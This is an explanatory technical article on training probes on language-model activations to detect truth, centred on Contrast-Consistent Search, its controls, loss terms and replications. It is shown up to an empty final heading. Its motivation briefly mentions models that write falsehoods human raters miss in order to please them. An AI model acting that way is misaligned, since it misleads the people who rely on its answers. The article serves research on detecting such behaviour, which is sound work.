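# Probes trained for logical consistency in Transformer language models

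## What a probe is and what its accuracy shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations while keeping the model's own weights fixed. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes from a sentence as it predicts the next word. The lists for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" differ. Part of the difference might mark the first sentence as true and the second as false, or it might only mark the word "not". Researchers use probes to distinguish these possibilities. One family of probes is trained to follow rules of logic: a statement and its negation must get opposite values, and whatever a true statement implies must also be true.

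### Activations, layers and probes

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps, written here as in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026). First, attention brings in information from other positions, giving u = h + Attention(h), where h is the vector from the layer below. Then a small feed-forward network (MLP) works on each position separately, and the layer outputs u + MLP(u). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a five-token sentence yields 160 activations.

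In models that generate text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The two example sentences first differ at the third token, so the activations at "Paris" and "is" are identical in both sentences at every layer. Researchers who probe a whole statement usually read the activation at the last token, because it is the only position where the model has had access to every word. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does this for its truth probes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that the next-token prediction depends solely on the last token's activation at the top layer, so everything relevant to that prediction has to end up there. The common alternative is to average over all tokens, as one of the baseline probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does.

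A linear probe takes one activation x and computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a vector with as many entries as x, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, stores the activations from one layer, and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe receives only these activations, not the text of the statements. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and p depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

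A probe with one hidden layer computes p = sigmoid(v·g(Wx + c) + b), where W is a matrix, v and c are vectors, and g replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decision boundary can bend, unlike that of a linear probe, which is always flat. On Llama-3-8B, a probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 4.1 million adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

The preference for linear probes rests partly on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, separate a weak form (some features are linear) from a strong one (all are) and find much better support for the weak form. So when a linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the information. For example, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the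 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.9% accuracy at its best layer, while an attention probe, which learns how to weight the token positions, reached 88.0%.

The two standard scores for a probe are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples the probe classifies correctly, where p above 0.5 usually counts as "true". It means little without the base rate, since a probe that always outputs "true" is 90% accurate on a set where 90% of statements are true. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

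AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are logically consistent. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is 1, although accuracy at the 0.5 threshold is only 75%. If the 0.4 belongs to "Paris is in France" and the 0.3 to "Paris is not in France", the two probabilities add up to 0.7 instead of the 1 that logical consistency requires.

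### Decoding, representing, using

If a linear probe sorts unseen statements about cities into true and false with 95% accuracy, then a classifier can decode truth values from the model's activations, at least for statements like those in the test set. This accuracy alone does not show that the model represents truth. That would require the feature the probe relies on to track truth even when topic, wording and grammar change, rather than something that happened to accompany truth in the data, such as how often two place names occur together. The accuracy also does not show that the model uses the feature, meaning that changing the feature would change the model's output.

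Early probing work often failed to distinguish these claims. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. He shows that later researchers took good probe performance as a sign of quality, readability or extractability, often without defining these terms. He attributes the problem to the set-up. The model learns its task first, the probe then learns a different task, and the probe's score doesn't measure what the model was doing.

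Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can decode a property the model does not use for its task. The task in their experiment was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They filtered a large dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 for training. Tense cannot help with the answer in these pairs because it never varies. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on equally many pairs drawn from the full dataset, where tense varies. They then froze all the encoders and probed them for the tense of new sentences.

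Probing accuracy was not lower for the encoders trained on past-tense data, although it should have been if it tracked what a model needs. For one recurrent encoder, the probe found the tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, against a baseline of 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, it fell to roughly 63%, but it was still above the baseline and nearly the same in both conditions. In a further test, the task was to judge whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance.

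These encoders were not Transformers, so the result needed checking in Transformers too. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could decode how deeply nested the current position was. Erasing that information from the activations did not reduce accuracy at all on the harder test sets. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. The models are tiny, however. The separation between what can be decoded and what the model uses is also less clean than these figures suggest, because a further intervention indicated that the decoded directions help determine where attention should go.

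A large model can also encode information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate from about fifty. A linear probe trained on the model's final-layer activations recovered the right candidate 73.9% of the time. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some middle-layer activations in vision Transformers influenced the model's count of objects even though a probe could barely decode the count from them. Whether a probe's accuracy is high or low, it therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output.

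### Controls

Even the claim that a probe can decode a property from a model's representations needs a comparison. A probe with enough parameters and data can learn the task by itself, and a dataset can contain cues that reveal the answer. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with one part deliberately corrupted and compare the results.

The easiest control is to shuffle the training labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for thirteen models on a three-class task, and accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to an average of 0.332, which is chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether a medical answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77, and shuffling brought the mean over all layers down to 0.488. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and correctness, but also their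 link to vocabulary, topic, sentence length and everything else, so a probe that relied wholly on vocabulary would also fall to chance. The second paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and no spurious structure therefore goes too far.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows why a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a classifier that doesn't use the language model. Its probe sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy at layer 11, compared with 10.6% when the labels were shuffled. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6%, so layer 11 added nine points, much less than the comparison with shuffled labels suggests.

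Random features are another baseline. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) permutes the activations so that each one is paired with the target of another input. This is mathematically equivalent to shuffling the targets, so it has the same limitation.

An untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights, is a more informative baseline. It has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input words, and a probe can exploit that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon, fed 300 film-review sentences to a randomly initialised BERT, an early Transformer. A simple probe still predicted their sentiment with some success. The paper proposes counting a finding only when the trained network outperforms the randomised one, and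 for finer comparisons it suggests networks with a single reinitialised block or partly trained checkpoints. In the Paris example, random weights would produce different activations for the sentence with "not" and the sentence without it, so a probe could separate the two on a network that has never learned where Paris is.

Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "cat", for example, had the same meaningless tag. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A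 probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but far more of the larger probe's success came from what it could memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point.

Selectivity assumes that activations contain nothing that would help a probe predict random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this seems false. Its probing method scored 74.5% on the random tags, even though other tests had marked it as the most selective. Activations carry the identity of the word, which is all a probe needs to learn the control task. Belinkov adds that assigning each word a random label suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend this to properties of whole sentences, such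 as truth.

One answer is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into another run of the model. Activations from early positions worked more often than those from late ones, so a probe might have scored well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so position predicted the shuffled labels as well as it had the real ones. The real probes still scored higher, on average by 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. The same control could be applied to a truth probe by shuffling labels separately among affirmative and among negated sentences. The probe would beat that control only if it separated true from false within each group.

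In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They generated pairs of sentences from a common template, one with the concept and one without, so that sentence structure would not reveal the label. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for ambition reached 91% accuracy at layer 15. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they randomised the labels or the input tokens, and even a probe cut to 40 parameters stayed at 75% or better on the layers they examined. But the average of the starting vectors, before the first layer, already gave 87%, so for short texts the words alone are nearly enough to detect the concept. They also found that such averages stop tracking the concept in longer stories, while the activation at the latest word still tracks it, which is better evidence that the layers contribute something.

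### Statements with logical structure

The truth values of statements depend on each other, unlike labels for a property such as ambition. If a probe for ambition outputs 0.9 on one sentence, hardly anything follows about its output on another, so the researcher can only compare outputs with human labels one at a time.

A few terms make this exact. The negation of a statement A, "not A", is true exactly when A is false. The conjunction "A and B" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. The implication "if A then B" is false in a single case, when A is true and B is false. A valuation assigns true or false to every statement in a set. With A as "Paris is in France" and B as "Paris is in Europe", there are four valuations of the pair, and each fixes the values of the compound statements:

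| A | B | not A | A and B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

Five statements can be labeled "true" or "false" in 32 ways. Only the four rows of the table are logically consistent, so labels assigned at random would be consistent one time in eight, and that chance shrinks fast as statements are added. Geography rules out one of these rows, because France is in Europe and so A cannot be true while B is false.

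The same table also gives rules for probabilities if we divide a total weight of 1 among its rows and define the probability of a statement as the weight of the rows in which it is true. The probabilities of A and "not A" then add up to one, which is called negation consistency. If A implies B, the second row is excluded, so A is true only in the first row, while B is true in the first and the third. B must therefore be at least as probable as A, which is called implication consistency. A conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts.

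Older work on logic and probing did not use such rules. In *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen and Gao (2021) probed for information that symbolic inference systems need, such as which phrases in two sentences correspond in meaning. They checked each prediction against its own label, and no prediction constrained any other. They also used control tasks and baselines of plain word vectors.

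Researchers can also test a probe for consistency, which requires no labels. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France", at least one value is much too high, and a researcher can see this without knowing where Paris is. The test also catches a probe that has only learned to associate "Paris" with "France", because it will give high values to both sentences. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2022, uses the consistency requirement to train probes without labels.

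A probe that detects the word "not" is harder to catch because it gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to its negation, so the scores in each pair add up to one. But it fails on implication, where a sentence should score at least as high as any sentence that implies it. "Paris is in Spain" implies "Paris is not in France", yet the probe gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

A probe that passed every consistency test could still be wrong, because an assignment of truth values that counts "Paris is in Spain" and everything that follows from it as true is as consistent as the correct one. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore make coherence only one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, uniformity across subject matters, and use by the model. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

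## Training a probe on statements and their negations

A probe trained on labels is only as reliable as the people who wrote them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) sought a way to train a probe when nobody can supply correct labels. Models trained to imitate people also learn their misconceptions, and models trained to please human raters may write falsehoods the raters don't notice. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), their method, trains a linear probe on a model's activations for unlabelled yes-no questions. It assumes that few features other than truth take opposite values on a statement and its negation.

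### Contrast pairs and centring

CCS first turns every question into a contrast pair by adding each of the two possible answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x+, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x−, "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, though neither contains the word "not". Other answers work too, as long as they exclude each other. For a film review, the question can be whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one text ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". For news articles, which had four possible topics, Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and a random wrong one as choices 1 and 2. They therefore used the labels to build these pairs, but not to train the probe.

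The frozen model reads the two texts separately, and the researcher stores the activation at the last token of each. These activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. The probe should detect the second difference, but it could achieve perfect negation consistency by detecting only the first, just like a probe that detects the word "not". It would then label every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation.

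A simplified model shows why the "Yes" and "No" texts need separate means. Suppose every activation has the form q ± a ± d. The vector q depends on the question, a is added for "Yes" and subtracted for "No", and d is added if the text is true and subtracted if it is false. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the d's cancel in each mean. The "Yes" mean is then q̄ + a and the "No" mean is q̄ − a, where q̄ is the average of q. Subtracting each mean from its own group of activations leaves q − q̄ ± d, which depends on truth but not on the answer word. A single mean over all texts would be q̄, and subtracting it would leave the ±a term.

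Centring works less well when the answers are unbalanced. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the "Yes" mean also contains 0.8d. After centring, a true "Yes" text keeps only 0.2d, while a true "No" text has 1.8d. If "Yes" is always right, centring removes the truth component completely. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which avoids the problem but requires knowing the labels.

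They also rescaled the activations, but found this less important than subtracting the means. However, subtracting the means only removes what all "Yes" texts have in common. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left might not be knowledge.

### The two terms of the loss

The probe is a linear one, p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b), where x now stands for the centred activation. The same θ and b produce both p(x+) and p(x−). Training adjusts them to minimise the average, over all contrast pairs, of

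L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The first part is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part is the confidence term, the square of the smaller probability. Five pairs of outputs show how they combine:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
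| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could set θ and b to zero and output 0.5 for every text. Its probabilities would always add up to one, but it would have learned nothing. The confidence term rules this out with a penalty of 0.25. With the confidence term alone, a probe could output 0 for every text, as in the last row. The consistency term rules this out. Both terms penalise a probe that outputs 1 for every text.

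Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. The term enforces this law only in combination with the consistency term, because on its own it is zero for the pair (0, 0), where neither answer counts as true.

In the second row, most of the loss comes from the confidence term, although the outputs also don't add up to one. The derivative of the loss is 0.2 with respect to p(x+) and 0.8 with respect to p(x−), so lowering the smaller output reduces the loss four times as fast as lowering the larger one. Once the two add up to less than one, the consistency term pushes the larger one back up. Training thus moves the pair towards (1, 0), where the loss is zero.

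If a probe outputs the same p for every text, its loss is p² + (2p − 1)². This is lowest at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.2, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compares the losses of trained probes with 0.2.

The loss can have several local minima, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting directions, with 1,000 passes through the data each time. They kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels either.

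### From two outputs to one answer

After training, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

The probe predicts "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5. The pair (0.95, 0.05) gives a p̃ of 0.95, and the pair (0.8, 0.3) gives 0.75. The other three pairs in the table all give 0.5, so the probe makes no prediction for those questions.

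The prediction p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). Because the sigmoid is increasing, this happens exactly when θ·x+ is larger than θ·x−. The predicted answer therefore depends only on which activation lies further along θ, and not on b. High accuracy is no evidence that a CCS probe is consistent, because a pair such as (0.9, 0.7) badly violates negation consistency but still counts as correct if the answer is "Yes".

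### Which group is the true one

Training can sort texts into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is the true one. Suppose a probe outputs 0.95 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.05 for "Are cats mammals? No", and is right about every other question. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns each output p into 1 − p. The pair becomes (0.05, 0.95) and every answer is now wrong, but the loss for the pair is still 0.0025. The loss also stays the same for any other pair whose outputs add up to one. For the remaining pairs, the loss changes for reasons unrelated to truth, because the confidence term depends only on the smaller output. For example, (0.8, 0.3) has a loss of 0.10, and its reversal, (0.2, 0.7), has a loss of 0.05.

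Burns and colleagues computed a probe's accuracy under both labellings of a test set and reported the higher one. A probe that gets 30% of the answers right under one labelling therefore scores 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. As Roger notes, choosing the better labelling uses one bit of information from the test labels. This choice would add about two percentage points on average for a probe that guessed independently on each of 400 questions. It can add far more for a probe with an arbitrary direction, which may by chance put most of the true texts on the same side.

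The paper's appendix proposes a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe correctly puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" into different groups, exactly one of them is true. The conjunction "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" must then be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The researcher can work this out without knowing where Paris is. Whichever group the probe puts the conjunction in is therefore the false one.

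Burns and colleagues suggested that this could be done in principle if the model can handle conjunctions. The probe, which was trained on single statements, has to handle them too. Centring also causes a problem if every conjunction in a set is false, because in the simplified model above the means then contain the whole truth component, and subtracting them removes it. The researcher would have to reuse the means from the single statements or add conjunctions of statements from the same group, since some of those conjunctions are true.

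Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, took up the idea and used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. *CCS on compound sentences* tested CCS probes on Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. On both models, probes trained on single answers correctly classified 75.9% of single answers and about 75% of conjunctions of two answers, but only 64% and 61% of disjunctions (sentences with "or"). At these accuracies, a single conjunction could easily give the wrong sign, so a majority vote over many would be safer.

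Other solutions are less elegant. One statement that is certainly true would determine the sign if the probe classified it correctly, but this requires one label. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for such probes, avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which adjusts a classifier's output with two learned numbers. Fitting those numbers ordinarily requires labelled examples.

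### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released from 2019 to 2021. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text in both directions and don't generate text. GPT-J generates text from left to right, as current chat models do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training in question answering.

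The activations came from the last token in the last layer. For encoder-decoder models, the experimenters tried both the encoder and the decoder and kept whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. When they used the encoder, they gave it both the question and the proposed answer, because the question alone would have been identical for both members of a pair.

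The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, entailment between sentences, story endings, yes-no questions and everyday physical reasoning. The experimenters drew 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest), and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. Since a model's answers can depend on the wording of a question, they used 8 to 13 differently worded prompts for each dataset. They centred the activations separately for each prompt, then trained one probe on all the prompts of a dataset.

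They compared CCS with two other ways of getting answers. Zero-shot answering takes the answer to which the model itself gives the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, the calibrated version moves the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side. This raised mean accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The other comparison was a labelled probe, trained by logistic regression on the same activations, which they treated as a ceiling. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets:

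| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 89.8 (1.9) |
| T0 | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 90.5 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 83.7 (2.4) |

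CCS was about two points less accurate than zero-shot answering on RoBERTa and about thirteen points less accurate on T0. The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which inflated its zero-shot accuracy. Training a single CCS probe on all ten datasets raised CCS's accuracy on T0 to 84.8% but hardly changed the mean for the other models.

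The average lead of four points over zero-shot answering is well outside the sampling error, which Burns and colleagues put at 0.8 points at most. But most of that lead comes from T5, where it was 12.7 points. It averaged less than two points across the other four models in the mean. CCS was also more than twelve points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained much more linearly decodable information about the answers than CCS recovered.

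CCS results varied less from prompt to prompt than calibrated zero-shot results, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 points. This may be partly because the CCS probe was trained on unlabelled examples of every prompt and its scores could not fall below 50%.

### Misleading prompts and other tasks

CCS was meant to recover what a model has worked out even when its output is false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put questions with absurd answers before each prompt, for example that telescopes use eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected models to imitate this prefix and answer wrongly.

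With misleading prompts, calibrated zero-shot accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Results for the other models barely changed or followed a different pattern. Zero-shot accuracy rose by three points on GPT-J, and CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot answering did on DeBERTa. The evidence that CCS is robust to misleading prompts therefore comes mainly from one model.

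The result also depends on which part of UnifiedQA the activations come from. With decoder activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy. The main experiment used the encoder, which is further from the output.

The prefix may not have made UnifiedQA imitate falsehoods. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have confused the model. On film reviews, UnifiedQA gave "positive" and "negative" the highest probabilities without the prefix, but with it many irrelevant words ranked higher, including numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues interpret this as some evidence of imitation, but a confused model could produce the same pattern. Either way, the experiment does not show a model that knows the answer and asserts something else, and the paper did not test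 deliberate deception.

A different experiment gives better evidence that CCS doesn't just copy the model's output. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa that had not been fine-tuned and could only fill in masked words. They gave it product reviews without masks and put the word "positive" or "negative" before each review instead of after it, so the output at the last token should contain little information about the sentiment. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this case.

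Burns and colleagues also trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. For most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on the dataset itself, even where the answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No". Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned which answer is more frequent in its dataset could not transfer this way. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task.

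Two choices made transfer easier, however. The researchers centred each dataset's activations with that dataset's own means, and they scored each test set using the better of the two possible labellings. A direction could therefore transfer well even if its "true" end became the "false" end on the new task.

### A repeat of the experiments

After finding major bugs in the original code, Roger repeated the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe trained on all of these datasets was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each, which supports the claim that CCS finds something the tasks have in common.

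As a baseline, he measured the accuracy of the random directions from which CCS starts, without any training. On some of the easier datasets they averaged 75%, because a random direction can separate true from false texts quite well by chance, and the evaluation then uses whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy. An accuracy of 71% or 75% is therefore less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. The baseline also helps explain why CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, as Burns and colleagues had found.

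Replying to Roger's post, Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline. He pointed out that CCS reached about 95% accuracy where random probes reached 75%, so it made a fifth as many errors. He also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA's training on question answering may have made the distinction between right and wrong answers unusually prominent.

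Roger then measured the loss on test questions, which the original paper had not reported. It was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes had overfitted. They had been trained for logical consistency, but on new questions they often gave both answers a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0. Their accuracy stayed high because the prediction depends only on which output is larger, and the right answer usually had the larger output.

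Burns considered this less important. He regards CCS as a way of sorting texts into two groups, and since it needs no labels, a researcher can always include the questions of interest in the training data. That is a reasonable defence of CCS as a method for answering questions, but not as evidence that a model represents something that obeys the rules of probability, because such a representation should follow them on questions outside the training set too.

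GPT-J is the most relevant of the six models to current ones because it is the only one that just generates text from left to right. CCS reached only 61.7% accuracy on it. Roger found that adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a labelled probe remained accurate. The drop was smaller with activations from eight layers earlier. He suggests that the last layer of such a model mostly contains the information needed to predict the next word, which reflects the truth of the text only when the answer comes last. On UnifiedQA, the added words made no difference.

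CCS is still used on newer models. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal extend it in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* to check whether a model's representations of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the polarity of the statements changes. Burns later worked with researchers at Anthropic on *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), which instead trains the language model itself without human labels. On common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness, the paper reports results competitive with training on human labels.

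## What each part of the negation loss does

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that rewards logical consistency. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) argued that the pairs are responsible for almost all of its success, which researchers often attribute to the loss. The evidence was already in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same pairs.

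### Principal components of the differences

The simplest of these methods is CRC-TPC, short for Contrastive Representation Clustering via the Top Principal Component. It starts from the same centred activations as CCS but has no training loop. For each question, the researcher subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the top principal component, the unit vector w along which these differences vary most. The predicted answer is "Yes" if w·(x+ − x−) is above zero and "No" if it is below. As with CCS, which side corresponds to "Yes" has to be determined separately.

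In the simplified model used above to explain centring, every centred activation has the form q − q̄ ± d, where q depends on the question and the sign of d depends on whether the answer is right. Subtraction removes q − q̄ and leaves 2d if "Yes" is right and −2d if "No" is right. All the variation among the differences then lies along d, so PCA finds the truth direction. Real differences also contain other features, and the method works only if truth accounts for more of the variation than any other feature does.

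CRC-TPC averaged 69.2% accuracy over the original models and datasets, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A variant that applies linear discriminant analysis to the differences averaged 69.8%. Emmons therefore puts the alternatives at 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. These ratios slightly overstate how close the methods are, because no method could score below 50% in that evaluation. Counting only the points above 50%, the ratios are 91% and 93%. The gap is still small, and smaller than the variation between prompts.

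Emmons suggests that the gap might come from the bias b, which CCS learns and the other methods lack. For a given direction, b doesn't affect the answers CCS predicts, so it could matter only by changing which direction training finds.

CRC-TPC also contains a consistency requirement of its own. Let a and c be the projections of x+ and x− onto w. Both average zero after centring, so the variance that PCA maximises is

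Var(a − c) = E[a²] + E[c²] − 2E[ac]

The first two terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the total when a and c have opposite signs, which corresponds to negation consistency. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose. CCS and CRC-TPC therefore both combine confidence with consistency, so measuring what consistency contributes requires separating the two properties, not just comparing the two methods.

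### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, did this on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. They used nine datasets and trained each probe from 30 random starting points. They probed two positions in each text, the answer word at the end and the full stop after it.

With the complete loss, accuracy at the answer word was 99% or 100% on three sets of simple statements: comparisons, Spanish–English translations, and cities and their countries. It was 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB film reviews. The starting point made almost no difference on these five datasets but mattered a lot on the other four. Accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of entailment questions, averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and accuracy on COPA and RTE was close to chance.

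They then removed one term of the loss at a time on the five datasets where CCS worked. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over starting points in brackets:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (0) | 100 (1) | 66 (11) | 59 (7) |
| Translations | 99 (0) | 96 (8) | 64 (13) | 74 (14) |
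| Cities | 99 (0) | 98 (4) | 70 (14) | 67 (12) |
| Amazon | 93 (0) | 94 (0) | 67 (9) | 64 (11) |
| IMDB | 87 (0) | 81 (9) | 60 (6) | 58 (7) |

Probes trained without the consistency term lost at most six points, while those trained without the confidence term lost between 26 and 35. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, therefore matters less on these data, and a probe trained on it alone may be no better than a random direction.

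The confidence term can work by itself because the set-up of the experiment stops a probe from satisfying it by outputting 0 for every text. The probes had no bias b, and the projections of centred activations average zero, so some outputs must lie above 0.5 and others below. Schouten and Bloem also used a symmetric version of the term, which penalises the smallest distance between either output in the pair and either extreme, 0 or 1.

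The last column tests the original reason for the confidence term, which was to rule out the useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Such a probe can arise when its vector θ shrinks to zero, or when θ points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. The second case is common because researchers often have fewer texts than an activation has entries. Keeping the length of θ at 1 fixes the first case, and removing the directions without variation before training fixes the second.

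The consistency term with both fixes worked less well than CCS, which suggests that the confidence term does more than prevent the 0.5 solution. Either fix alone did little better, reaching 77% at most. The fixes themselves did no harm, since CCS was as accurate with both of them as without.

### The pull towards high variance

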